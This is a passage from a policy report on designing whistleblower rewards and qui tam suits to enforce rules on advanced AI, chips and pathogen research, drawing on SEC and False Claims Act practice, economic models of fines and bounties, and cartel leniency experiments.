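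This reluctance could have an innocent reason. Large companies can afford long trials, and an office with few lawyers might do more good by bringing several smaller cases. The effect on deterrence is still worrying for advanced AI and chips, where the companies most able to do serious damage are among the richest in the world.

Relators also differ in why they sue. *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet 2012) describes an earlier study by Engstrom, *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, which covered more than 4,000 suits and found that business competitors often won but recovered little. Engstrom suggests that some competitors use these suits as a tactic in a wider commercial dispute. AI developers and chipmakers have plenty of rivals who might do the same, which isn't necessarily bad, since a competitor may recognise a violation that an ordinary investigator would miss.

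Repeat relators are more controversial. RACmonitor's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Government Dismissal of Cases Brought by Corporate Whistleblower* describes a company, NHCA, that interviewed the defendants' current and former employees for what it called a research study, then used their answers in qui tam suits. The government objected to these "false pretenses" and had the suits dismissed. Yet it later joined a case about inflated billing by nursing homes in New York, brought by another professional relator, the data firm Integra Med Analytics. A ban on repeat relators would have stopped both companies, so controlling how relators collect evidence makes more sense than limiting how often they sue.

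Engstrom (2014), in *Private Enforcement's Pathways*, examined about 6,000 suits and rejected critics' claim that the growth in qui tam litigation was an inefficient "gold rush" created by specialist lawyers and opportunistic relators. But he found support for the concern that private enforcers look for ambiguous regulations and use them to sue whole industries, including in cases that public-minded prosecutors would reject. One of his case studies is health care kickbacks, where critics object that relators use the False Claims Act to enforce separate kickback laws under which Congress gave private people no right to sue.

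Qui tam suits can change what a law means over time. A prosecutor who thinks a legal theory goes too far can decline to pursue it, but a relator's lawyer with a possible 30% share has a reason to try it. Qui tam is therefore poorly suited to new technology rules with untested wording. If a legislature banned "dangerous" training runs and let anyone sue, courts might end up defining the term through cases chosen by profit-seeking lawyers.

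### How a tip becomes an SEC award

The SEC's scheme, which Congress created in 2010, begins with a tip instead of a lawsuit. Staff decide whether the tip deserves an investigation or could help one already under way. If the staff do nothing, the informant cannot take the case to court. If the SEC does bring a case and obtains sanctions above $1 million, it posts a public notice, and anyone who thinks their information helped has 90 days to apply for an award.

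Staff then make a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest, and the commissioners issue a final order. A successful informant receives 10% to 30% of the money collected, including money from related cases brought by some other authorities. The SEC pays the award from a fund of penalties collected from violators, so the award does not reduce victims' compensation.

Small awards are fairly predictable. If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC presumes the informant should receive the full 30%, unless they behaved badly or gave only limited help. In a case that brings in $10 million, the informant would therefore normally receive $3 million. For bigger cases, the percentage depends mainly on how important the information was and how much the informant helped afterwards. Reporting a problem inside the company can raise the percentage, while taking part in the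 violation can lower it, as happened with four awards in fiscal 2025.

The SEC received around 15,000 tips that year, excluding those from two people who sent nearly half of the total, and made awards to 48 people in 31 cases. That is about one recipient for every 300 tips, although most of the awards must have been for tips from earlier years. Staff also recommended 82 awards and 114 denials in preliminary decisions that year, and disposed of another 198 claims through a quicker summary procedure.

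The SEC's whistleblower awards fell from $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and just under $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Program Sees Dramatic Drop in 2025 Award Payouts*. The fall may exaggerate any change in policy because one case can dominate a year's total, as in 2023, when a single informant received $279 million. Still, potential informants will notice the trend, and two poor years in a row could discourage people with weaker or smaller cases.

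The SEC's annual report gives no figures for how long informants wait, either from tip to award or from award to payment. The accounts of its award fund suggest that the wait for payment can be long. The fund paid informants $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times the value of that year's new awards, so most of the money must have been for awards made in earlier years. A new scheme should publish its typical delays from the start, because a $3 million award next year is very different from the same award in eight years to someone deciding whether to risk a career.

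Relators can wait even longer. The two in the Janssen case filed their suit in 2012 and had still received nothing from it in 2026.

### Comparing the two forms

Qui tam protects much better against an agency that fails to act. In a hypothetical case, an agency takes up 60% of well-founded reports and wins 90% of those cases, so 54% of the violators pay. If relators can pursue the other 40% and win a quarter of them, another 10% pay. That 10% could matter a great deal if it consisted of the powerful companies that an agency prefers to avoid. The right to sue may also make officials take tips more seriously, since a relator could embarrass them by winning a case they had turned down.

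The protection disappears when the government opposes a suit. Jackson's right to continue alone lasted only until officials decided that her case conflicted with their policy. A government that wanted its AI companies to move fast could likewise stop relators from enforcing a limit on training. Qui tam therefore helps more when an agency is overworked or timid than when it wants the rule to fail.

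Qui tam does more to limit the number of weak claims, but agency awards are fairer to the accused. A tip costs almost nothing to send, so the SEC received about twenty tips for every qui tam suit that relators filed in 2025. A relator needs a lawyer, and a lawyer who gets paid only for winning will turn down hopeless cases. But an official can quietly set aside a bad tip, usually at no cost to the accused, while a bad lawsuit can leave the defendant paying legal fees for years. Since most suits that the government declines to join fail, some of the companies paying those fees have probably obeyed the rule.

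An agency can also keep more secrets. SEC informants can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, and the SEC withholds their names when it announces awards. A relator's name normally becomes public when the court lifts the seal, even if the case then fails. A lawsuit can also expose the defendant's information. A suit over an illegal pathogen experiment might depend on the experiment's methods, and one over an AI model might require experts on both sides to examine it. Judges can restrict access to such evidence, but each lawyer and expert who sees it adds some risk of a leak.

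But secrecy makes an agency harder to check. Engstrom could study which qui tam suits the Justice Department declined because the suits eventually produced public court records. Outsiders have no comparable record of the tips the SEC ignored. An agency award scheme could partly fix this by having an independent inspector review a random sample of rejected tips each year and publish the share that were wrongly rejected.

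The cost to the public depends on who investigates and litigates. Under an agency award, public employees do so in every case. When the government declines to join a qui tam suit, the relator's lawyers do most of the work, and the defendant pays their fees if it loses. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) quotes an estimate by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis that all the False Claims Act suits filed in 2018 cost the public less than $108.5 million. That is far less than the billions the government recovers in a typical year, even without counting any fraud that the suits deter.

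A case the government declines can still burden it, since the parties may demand its documents and witnesses. The personal blog post *Suing the Government in the Government's Name* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) rejects this objection in Jackson's case on the grounds that the government has nearly limitless resources. That might be true of the government as a whole, but a small regulator has far less to draw on. BIS has so few export control officers abroad that a single demanding lawsuit could take up much of its capacity in a region.

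An agency award seems the better starting point for most restrictions on dangerous technology, because the evidence is often hazardous, the rules are new, and a mistaken lawsuit could delay useful research for years. The case for qui tam is strongest where a rule is clear and the likely violators are companies that officials hesitate to confront. A false statement to a regulator about a model's training compute is a good example.

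A legislature could also combine the two forms by giving the agency a fixed period, perhaps a year, to act on a tip before the informant can sue. The deadline would need an exception for active investigations, or informants might file suits that alert the suspects.

### The constitutional challenge to qui tam

An American legislature also has reason for caution because courts might abolish qui tam suits altogether. Article II of the US Constitution gives executive power to the president, and some judges doubt that Congress can let private people use part of it.

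The main test so far began in 2019, when Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer and related companies of misrepresenting patients' medical conditions to Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. The government declined to join, and she litigated for five more years, according to National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026). On 30 September 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, of a federal trial court in Florida, dismissed the suit. Mizelle held that a relator such as Zafirov is an "officer of the United States". The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint such officers, but relators appoint themselves by filing a complaint.

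Under the Supreme Court's test, an officer must exercise significant government authority and hold a continuing position. On 1 September 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court above Mizelle's, unanimously ruled that relators do not hold a continuing position. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, the court reasoned that a relator's role ends with the case, pays at most a single contingent reward and belongs to one person. The judges compared relators to the surgeon in an 1879 case, who examined pension applicants for a fee when the government needed him and was not an officer.

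This ruling upheld qui tam on narrow grounds. The judges settled the question with the "continuing position" test, so they did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) points out that Mizelle had already found that relators exercise "core executive power", which gives the defendants some hope when the case returns to her court.

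The Eleventh Circuit sent two questions back to the lower court. One concerns the Vesting Clause, which gives the president executive power, and the other concerns the Take Care Clause, which requires the president to ensure that officials faithfully execute the law. Ropes & Gray explain that both depend on whether a private citizen can enforce federal law without adequate presidential oversight. On 12 November, the court sent another qui tam case back to a lower court in light of its ruling (Minsky 2026, *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling*).

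Several other courts could reach these questions first:

- In the Third Circuit, Janssen is challenging qui tam as part of its appeal. The judges heard arguments in March 2026 and then referred the parties to mediation, so they may never rule.
- In the Fifth Circuit, a medical practice that lost a Medicare fraud trial is appealing in a case called *Taylor*. The full court upheld qui tam in 2001, but Judges Duncan and Ho have since expressed doubts. According to A Plebe's Site, Willett added his own in a concurrence to the Jackson ruling.
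- In the First Circuit, defendants from Maine have filed an appeal about whether a relator can keep taking part after the government joins.

The Sixth Circuit refused to reconsider the issue in January 2026, and in May the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that raised it. Every appeals court that has decided a challenge to qui tam has rejected it, so relators can still sue nationwide. But three justices, Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett, have said that the arguments against qui tam deserve attention. A technology law may need to last for decades, and a legislature can't be confident that its qui tam provisions will survive that long.

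Agency awards largely avoid this problem because public officials decide whether to prosecute. Stronger government control would also make qui tam easier to defend. Li (2025) argues in *Revisiting the False Claims Act* that the Act's constitutionality depends heavily on the Justice Department's power over relators, yet the department rarely uses that power. She proposes allowing relators to pursue cases the department declines only if those cases are about as strong as the ones the government brings itself, and confirming the government's broad authority to object to settlements.

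Both changes would make the relator less independent, and independence is the main advantage of qui tam over an agency award. If officials had to agree that each declined case was strong enough to proceed, they could block suits against powerful companies that they had been reluctant to sue themselves. A legislature that still wants private suits could include a fallback in the law, so that if a court struck down the right to sue, each pending complaint would become a tip and its relator could claim an agency award.

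## Setting the fine and the reward

The fine has to deter potential violators, and the reward has to persuade people who know about a violation to report it. Most American schemes set the reward as a percentage of the fine. In the 1970s, economists debated a simpler arrangement in which whoever caught the violator kept the whole fine. Their debate shows why a designer should set the two amounts separately.

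### When the hunter keeps the fine

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed letting private people and firms investigate and prosecute violations. The first to win a conviction would keep the entire fine, and anyone who prosecuted and lost would repay the defendant's legal costs. They were worried about corruption, because a public inspector usually gains less from enforcing a rule than the offender stands to lose, so both can profit from a bribe. A private enforcer who keeps the whole fine has little reason to accept a bribe smaller than the fine.

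Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that private hunters would catch more violators than society wants to pay to catch. Suppose each violation does $12 million of harm. Fining every violator $12 million and fining one in ten $120 million both produce an expected penalty of $12 million, but the second takes far less investigating. A public agency can therefore announce the higher fine and cut its staff. Private hunters would instead hire more investigators, because each conviction would earn them ten times as much, and they would catch more than one violator in ten.

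Landes and Posner show that this happens even if the higher fine deters so many people that the hunters win fewer convictions in total. Competing hunters spend as much on each conviction as it earns them, and more spending per offender makes each offender more likely to be caught. Landes and Posner acknowledge that they are comparing hunters with an ideal agency, and a real one may be slow or short of money. Even for a ban on something catastrophic, where catching too many violators may not seem like a problem, the extra investigations use up money and skilled people, and at any given fine, more prosecutions will usually mean more wrongful convictions.

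Paying out the whole fine as the reward has another flaw. A violator who hears that investigators are close can have a friend report the offence, and the two of them get the fine back.

In *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, Polinsky (1979) found that bounty hunters can also enforce too little, especially when a violation is very harmful. They have to cover their costs from fines, and there are fewer fines to collect as deterrence improves.

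In a version of his worked example with round numbers, 1,000 people each own $100,000, and a fine can take all of it. Their potential gains from breaking a rule are spread evenly from zero to $100,000. Catching violators costs $25 million multiplied by the share caught.

- If hunters catch 75% of violators, 250 people still break the rule. The hunters spend $18.75 million and collect the same amount in fines, so they break even.
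- If hunters catch 90%, only 100 people break the rule. The hunters spend $22.5 million but collect just $9 million.

Competing hunters would therefore stop at 75%, however much harm the remaining violations did. A public agency could go further because taxes can cover its losses.

Polinsky proposes paying hunters a different amount from the fine. In this example, a reward of $250,000 per violator, two and a half times the fine, would make it worthwhile for hunters to catch 90% of violators. If society wanted to catch only half, $50,000 would be enough. Setting the reward separately from the fine can therefore correct both Polinsky's problem and the one that Landes and Posner found.

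This works only if bounty hunters compete. A company with the sole right to hunt would realise that deterring violations reduces its income, and in this example no reward could persuade it to catch more than half of the violators. A legislature should therefore avoid giving one firm the exclusive right to enforce a limit on, say, training compute.

A reward below the fine leaves room for hush money, while a reward above it makes inventing offences more tempting. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that keeping the bounty close to the fine avoids many problems, but that raising fines and lowering bounties makes deterrence cheaper (*Expand Bounty Hunting*, Overcoming Bias).

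### When an insider will report

These models describe hunters who spend money looking for violations. An insider already knows about the violation and mostly risks a career. An insider who cares only about money will report when:

q × R > C

Here q is the probability that the informant gets paid, R is the reward, and C is the expected cost of reporting. For example, someone with a 60% chance of losing $3 million in future earnings has an expected cost of $1.8 million.

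The deterrence condition from the start of the report can be written in a similar way, with G as the violator's gain, F as the fine and p as the probability that the violator pays:

F > G ÷ p

R > C ÷ q

The fine depends on what the violator gains and how often violators pay, while the reward depends on what the informant could lose and how often informants get paid. There is therefore no reason to make the reward a fixed percentage of the fine.

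In a hypothetical case, the fine is $120 million, and an insider who reports has a 0.1 chance of being paid and an expected career loss of $1.8 million. She breaks even with a reward of $18 million ($1.8 million ÷ 0.1), or 15% of the fine. A 10% award would pay $12 million, which is worth $1.2 million to her given the 0.1 chance of payment, so she stays quiet. A 30% award would pay $36 million, which is worth $3.6 million to her, so she reports.

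The reward she needs falls quickly as payment becomes more reliable:

| Chance of payment | Break-even reward | Share of the fine | Expected penalty if insiders always report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $36 million | 30% | $6 million |
| 0.10 | $18 million | 15% | $12 million |
| 0.15 | $12 million | 10% | $18 million |
| 0.20 | $9 million | 7.5% | $24 million |
| 0.40 | $4.5 million | 3.75% | $48 million |

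Doubling the chance of payment raises the insider's expected payment as much as doubling the reward does, but it can deter violators much more. The last column shows this, assuming that the violator pays the fine if and only if the informant is paid, and that nobody else would have caught the violation.

Suppose the company would gain $40 million by breaking the rule. If a report has a 0.1 chance of leading to payment, a 30% award is enough for the insider to report, but the company's expected penalty is only $12 million, so it breaks the rule anyway. If the chance is 0.4, a 10% award is more than enough, and the expected penalty of $48 million deters the company. Spending on investigators to raise that chance may therefore achieve more than a bigger reward.

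How to attract more reports depends on why payment is unlikely. If an agency wins most of its cases but often refuses to pay the people who helped, fairer award decisions will bring in more reports without making any single case stronger.

Delay also raises the reward an insider needs. If she has to wait five years and discounts future money at 5% a year, her break-even reward rises from $18 million to about $23 million, or 19% of the fine.

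### What Givati's model adds

The reporting condition gives the smallest reward that will persuade one insider to report, but a legislature also has to decide whether that reward is worth offering. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati 2016) models an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who decides whether to report it. Reporting has a downside for the employee, who can also make a false report that sometimes succeeds.

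The best reward rises with the harm an employee suffers for reporting, up to a point, and then drops to zero. In the model, that harm counts as a loss to society, and if it is large enough, society does better to tolerate the violation. The best reward also rises and then drops to zero as false reports become more likely to succeed.

The drop to zero is reasonable for minor offences but matters much less for a violation that could kill thousands of people, because one person's ruined career is small by comparison. A government could also compensate the informant, although money may not make up for lost friends or poor health.

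Givati also uses the model to compare rewards with policing, and finds that rewards are better when the risk of false reports is small enough. Hiring an investigator uses up labour that could have done something else, whereas a reward only moves money from one person to another.

In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) uses a related model to advise the SEC and the US tax authority, the IRS. He recommends a larger reward when the violator's gain is high compared with the fine, when the informant has more to lose, and when a true report is more likely to fail.

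Minor violations often carry low fines, so they may need larger rewards than serious ones. For the expected fine to exceed the company's gain in the example, the government must collect a $120 million fine more than a third of the time, or a $60 million fine more than two thirds of the time. In this model, reaching the higher rate requires a larger reward, to attract employees who are more reluctant to report. But a reward set at 30% of the fine would fall from $36 million to $18 million.

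Givati suggests that a young employee at a start-up may need a larger reward than a car worker who is about to retire, because the young employee has more future earnings to lose. Someone who owns shares in the start-up might need still more, since a large fine would reduce the shares' value.

When Givati wrote, neither agency's rules for choosing a percentage included any of his three factors. This may be because officials can judge how much a tip helped them but would have to guess how much an informant will lose over the next thirty years. Potential informants also couldn't easily predict a reward based on that guess. A legislature could get some of the benefit of matching rewards to losses by setting higher rewards for whole industries where informants tend to lose more.

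Large rewards also have a drawback that Givati's model leaves out. In *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, De Mot (2024) considers employers who turn down productive workers for fear of being reported. A company with something to hide might also keep its engineers from seeing one another's work, which would reduce the number of witnesses.

### Choosing the form of the reward

A government can easily afford to pay informants a percentage of the money it collects, since it never pays out more than it receives. Percentages also give informants the largest rewards in the biggest cases, where they may face the most powerful opponents. But the informant gets little if the government cannot collect the fine, as with the chip resellers.

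A fixed sum removes that risk, and an insider can understand it without a lawyer. But a legislature may set it too low or forget to raise it. The $500,000 maximum in the Atomic Weapons Rewards Act would not cover a $1.8 million career loss even if payment were certain. Fixed sums suit cases where the violator has no money, or where the person most likely to report has little to lose, such as a warehouse worker who notices a suspicious shipment of chips.

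A cap stops a reward from growing far beyond what the insider needs to come forward. In the example, $18 million is enough, so a $36 million award is twice what she needs, although the extra might persuade a colleague with more to lose. But a cap can easily be too low. If her chance of being paid is 0.1, a reward capped at $10 million has an expected value of only $1 million to her. A legislature that wants a cap should first find out how often informants get paid.

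Very large rewards might also stop people from warning their employers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) summarises a model by Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar. In the model, an employee who reports internally can prevent a crime but gives up the reward for exposing one. Once the reward exceeds a certain size, most employees skip the internal report. In *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, Iwasaki later rejected the common claim that rewards considerably discourage internal reporting, arguing that it leaves out how whistleblowing works in practice and how much some employees care about other people.

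A minimum award helps because an insider then knows the least she can expect if her report succeeds. If awards range from 10% to 30% of the fine, a cautious insider will plan on 10%. Raising the minimum to 20% would persuade the insider in the example, but raising the maximum to 50% might make no difference to her. Where fines are small, a minimum in dollars would help. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000, and a useful minimum would probably have to be larger than the fine. The state would need to find the extra money elsewhere and check such claims with particular care.

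An agency can have discretion over whether to pay an award, or only over how much to pay. Before 2006, the IRS could choose whether to pay an informant at all, and could pay at most 15% of what it collected. Even the maximum would only have matched the expected loss of the insider in the example, and she couldn't have counted on getting it. Congress then made awards mandatory, set them at 15% to 30% and let informants appeal.

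*Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) uses the term "discretionary award" for a power like South Korea's to reward tips that don't lead to a successful prosecution. This power makes payment more likely. Suppose the insider has a 0.1 chance of a $12 million award and a separate 0.3 chance of a $2.5 million payment for a useful tip that never leads to a fine. Her expected payment is $1.2 million plus $750,000, or $1.95 million, slightly more than her expected loss. With the smaller payment available, a 10% award is enough. But she has to believe the agency will make that payment, so the agency should publish how often it does.

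Finally, Hanson suggests slowly raising the bounty as time passes after a crime. Hunters would solve easy cases early for a small bounty, and the bounty on hard cases would eventually grow large. This makes sense for professional investigators, who might not look at a difficult case until the bounty covers their costs.

If a reward rises over time, an insider who already knows what happened can wait for a larger payment. Suppose the reward is $20 million today and will be $25 million next year. An insider who expects to keep the evidence, and sees less than a 20% chance that someone else will claim the reward first, gains on average by waiting. A lone witness to an illegal pathogen experiment might therefore stay silent while the danger grew. A rising reward is safer when officials already know about an offence but not who committed it, as when they find smuggled chips in a data centre and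 don't know who shipped them. Even then, the increases should be small enough that an insider would lose on average by waiting.

### Whether money displaces moral motives

The reporting condition does not account for moral motives. Many people report violations because they think it is right, and a reward might weaken that motive. Underhill, in *Money That Costs Too Much*, uses the term "motivational crowding-out" for cases where paying for good behaviour undermines motives such as civic duty or professionalism. Researchers disagree about how common this is. Some find that rewards undermine people's own motives, while others find that the two can reinforce each other, as described in Feldman (2011), *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations*.

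In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) used experimental surveys of a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to compare monetary rewards with legal protection, a duty to report and liability for staying silent. In some cases, offering money led to less reporting than offering none. The employees were responding to imagined situations, and people may not know what they would do in a real one. Feldman also notes that people consistently think their own motives are purer than other people's, so surveys may understate how much money matters.

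*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* reports an experiment with a similar result, in which some incentive programmes produced less reporting than no programme. This may be because a reward leads people to treat reporting as a financial decision, and they then notice that it is a bad deal.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, observed actual choices in a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They put some of their 324 participants into firms of one manager and two employees, and the rest played members of the public. The manager could increase the firm's earnings by breaking a rule, which benefited the employees but cost six members of the public $1 each.

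Before learning what the manager had done, each employee decided whether to report any violation. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the employee also received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. In some sessions, members of the public could send the employee a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the violation had harmed them.

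Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the effect of public approval. Members of the public were also more likely to send approving messages to employees who had received a reward, though many critics expect the opposite. Nyreröd quotes Senator Harry Reid, who in 1998 mocked the IRS's scheme as a "Reward for Rats Program".

Public judgement made people more likely to report when the public knew about the harm, but less likely otherwise. Few people understand what harm an unlicensed training run might do, so an insider at an AI company might expect more criticism than thanks for reporting one. Whoever runs a scheme for such violations should let informants stay anonymous and explain to the public why the rule matters.

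Butler and colleagues describe two other laboratory experiments. Schmolke and Utikal found that even modest rewards increased reporting, and Breuer found a strong positive effect on reports of tax evasion, with little sign of crowding out. These results are encouraging, but in the Santa Barbara experiment the reward was certain and twice the cost of reporting, and nobody lost a job or a friend by reporting.

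A field experiment at the Afghan Ministry of Education gives more reason for concern. *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* describes how the researcher asked employees to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. The experiment varied whether reporting an absence earned money and whether employees thought it would have consequences:

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Employees saw examples of penalties that absentees might face | 15% reported | 10% reported |
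| Employees had a guarantee that the government would not see their reports | 6% reported | 12% reported |

The reward doubled reporting when reports could not hurt anyone, but cut reporting by a third when they could. The study concludes that people dislike taking money for harming others. This is a concern for enforcement bounties, because the reports are meant to lead to penalties. But the employees in the study were reporting colleagues for missing work, and many people would feel differently about reporting a company that had hidden a dangerous experiment. Penalizing companies and senior managers instead of junior staff might also make people less reluctant to report.

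The invented example can also show crowding out. Suppose doing the right thing is worth $2 million to the insider. That is more than her expected loss of $1.8 million, so she would report without any reward. Now suppose any payment halves this moral motive to $1 million. A 1% award, worth $120,000 to her given the 0.1 chance of payment, would bring the total to $1.12 million, too little for her to report. A 30% award would bring it to $4.6 million, and she would report.

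A reward can weaken people's non-financial motives for reporting, so a small one can be worse than none, although a large one can make up for the loss. A legislature that can afford only token payments would probably do better to spend the money on protecting informants and investigating their reports.

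## Rewarding participants in a conspiracy: lessons from cartels

When many people know a company's secret, one of them may well report it, even if each will probably keep quiet. Suppose 50 people work on an illegal training run, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If a bounty doubled each person's chance to 4%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 87%.

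### How fifty people might keep a secret

A careful company can reduce the 64% chance of exposure. If it hires only people it trusts, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance of exposure falls to 22%. If each person's chance stays at 2% but only 10 of the 50 see enough to recognise the breach, it falls to 18%.

Colleagues also share a boss and hear the same rumours, so they tend to stay quiet together. Suppose that in nine projects out of ten, the staff trust their managers and nobody reports. In the tenth, something destroys that trust, and each person has a 20% chance of reporting. Averaged over all ten projects, each person's chance of reporting is still 2%, but a given project has only about a 10% chance of being exposed, because all the reports come from the tenth project.

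Members may also wait for each other. Suppose each of them would give up $2 million to see the project exposed, but whoever reports it loses $1 million. A member will then report only if there is at least a 50% chance that nobody else will. If all n members are equally likely to report, and none would gain by acting differently, the chance q that each one reports satisfies:

(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/2

With two members, each member's chance of reporting (q) is 50% and the chance of exposure is 75%. With 50 members, q is 1.4% and the chance of exposure is 51%, so the larger group is less likely to be exposed.

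A bounty helps with this last problem because only people who report can collect it. If its expected value exceeds the $1 million cost of reporting, nobody gains by leaving the reporting to a colleague. A bounty can't make a technician recognise a breach, but it may tempt some of the people the company thought it could trust.

Governments have dealt with this kind of secret for decades in cartels, which are agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Courts won't enforce these agreements, so the companies have to meet, settle terms and check on one another. As a result, several people in each company end up with evidence.

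### Forgiving companies and paying employees

Competition authorities mostly rely on leniency. Since 1993, the United States has offered full amnesty to the first company to report its own cartel, and to its staff. This has produced many convictions, but the evidence that leniency deters cartels is mixed. A study by Miller suggests that the 1993 policy reduced cartel formation, while Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996.

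Leniency can reduce a fine to zero, but a company that doesn't expect to be caught gains little from that. A positive reward can leave the company better off than if it had stayed silent. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, compare leniency with rewards using a model of two competing companies.

Suppose one company could gain $140 million this year by undercutting its partner and reporting the cartel, with leniency sparing it any fine. The partner would then never cooperate again, which would cost the company $340 million in future profits. The company would therefore stay in the cartel unless the government offered a reward of more than $200 million on top of leniency. Voters might not accept paying that much to a guilty company.

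Aubert and colleagues argue that bounties for individual employees can deter cartels more cheaply. If 50 employees know about the cartel and each could claim a $5 million bounty, the company would have to pay each of them $5 million to stay silent, or $250 million in total, while the government would pay only one bounty.

These bounties work best alongside leniency for companies. A company that undercuts its partner is still guilty, so without leniency it must go on paying its employees to keep quiet. With leniency, it can confess, avoid the fine and stop paying them. In the example, if the 50 employees expect to stay for their whole careers, a bounty of just over $4 million ($200 million ÷ 50) would be enough to break up the cartel.

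That figure holds only if payment is certain and the informant suffers no retaliation. The insider in the earlier example, with a 0.1 chance of being paid and an expected career loss of $1.8 million, would need an offer of $58 million for reporting to be worth $4 million to her. The model also assumes that the company must pay all 50 employees to keep quiet. It would not have to pay loyal employees, so screening helps the company here too.

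Companies might also avoid replacing employees who know about the cartel, since each replacement is another person to pay for silence, and they might share less information internally. Aubert and colleagues see an advantage in some of these changes, because a company that can't reorganise freely makes less money from its cartel. Bounties also give employees a reason to keep incriminating documents that the company would rather destroy.

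The model also includes harm to honest companies. Competitors sometimes have good reasons to exchange information about costs or demand, and an authority could mistake this for price-fixing. Under a badly drafted ban on joint research, an authority could similarly mistake rival laboratories' sharing of safety findings for a violation.

### Cartels in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers count every cartel that forms, which is useful because nobody can count the real cartels that a policy prevents. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) describes its own experiment and an early one that Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten ran in 2007.

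In the 2007 experiment, players in groups of three sold identical goods for a single round. They could not discuss prices in one version. In the other three they could, but a group that did so risked fines of 10% of revenue. The first of these three had fines alone, the second added leniency (a reduced fine for players who reported), and the third gave players who reported a share of the other players' fines. Fewer cartels formed with leniency than with fines alone. More formed with the reward than with fines alone, although the reward should have reduced the number further than leniency did.

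Bigoni and colleagues had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome play in pairs for at least 20 rounds, usually keeping the same partner between rounds. Each player chose a price from 0 to 12. In theory, competition should lead both players to charge 3 and earn 100 points each. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but if one cut the price to 7 while the other still charged 9, the first earned 296 and the other earned 20.

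A pair that discussed prices counted as a cartel. In every version except the one without an antitrust law, the authority had a 10% chance of detecting each cartel in each round, and the fine was 200 points per player. Under leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing. Under the reward rule, that player also received the partner's 200-point fine.

| | No antitrust law | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
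|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per round that a pair without a cartel formed one | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Chance per round that a member reported a cartel | Not possible | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Share of pairs in a cartel in an average round | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Rewards led to the lowest prices, although 4.0 is still some way above the theoretical competitive price. They lowered prices by making cartels short-lived rather than rare. Players formed 120 cartels under the reward rule, and members reported 118 of them in the first round. Many players seem to have agreed to a cartel only to betray their partner. Pairs could also have exploited the rule by taking turns to report, but none did.

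In both experiments, rewards didn't reduce cartel formation below its level under leniency. The results differed on whether rewards do better than fines alone. One likely reason is that Bigoni's players met repeatedly and could learn that partners betray each other, while the 2007 players had a single round. Bigoni's players could also report in secret before anyone saw the prices.

The fines also differed. In the 2007 experiment, players who were undercut sold nothing, so they had no revenue and paid no fine. A player who undercut the others and then reported them would therefore have had no fines to share.

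Making violations short-lived is enough only if they do harm slowly. A price-fixing agreement that collapses at once costs customers little, and an illegal training run that takes months may do no damage if someone reports it in the first week. But a pathogen experiment could cause an accident on its first day, so a reward that tempted people to start one and then report it would be dangerous even if every report came quickly.

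In Bigoni's experiment, fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that remained. Some players who had been cheated reported the cartel to punish their partner, even though this meant paying the 200-point fine themselves, and the threat of being reported deterred others from cheating. In the Rome sessions, removing the option to report lowered the average cartel price from 5.0 to 3.6. A reporting channel that offers informants nothing can therefore help conspirators discipline each other.

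Neither experiment tested paying employees to report, since each player represented a whole company. In Bigoni's experiment, every report led to a conviction and nobody lost their career by reporting. The results are better evidence that rewards destroy trust between conspirators than evidence that a particular bounty would persuade an engineer to report.

### Rewards in South Korea, Britain and the United States

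South Korea's Fair Trade Commission has paid informants since 2005. Asia Economy's *Fair Trade Commission Likely to Award at Least 2 Billion KRW* describes the formula the commission used until recently. The basic reward was 10% of the first 5 billion won in fines, 5% of the next 15 billion and 2% of the rest. Informants received between 30% and 100% of that amount, depending on their evidence, up to 3 billion won.

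The largest award so far went to someone who reported seven steelmakers for fixing the price they paid for scrap metal. The companies were fined 300 billion won, and the informant received 1.76 billion won (about $1.5 million, or 0.6% of the fines) in 2021, according to Joo, in *Whistleblower in 'Steel Mill Scrap Collusion' to Receive 1.75 Billion KRW*.

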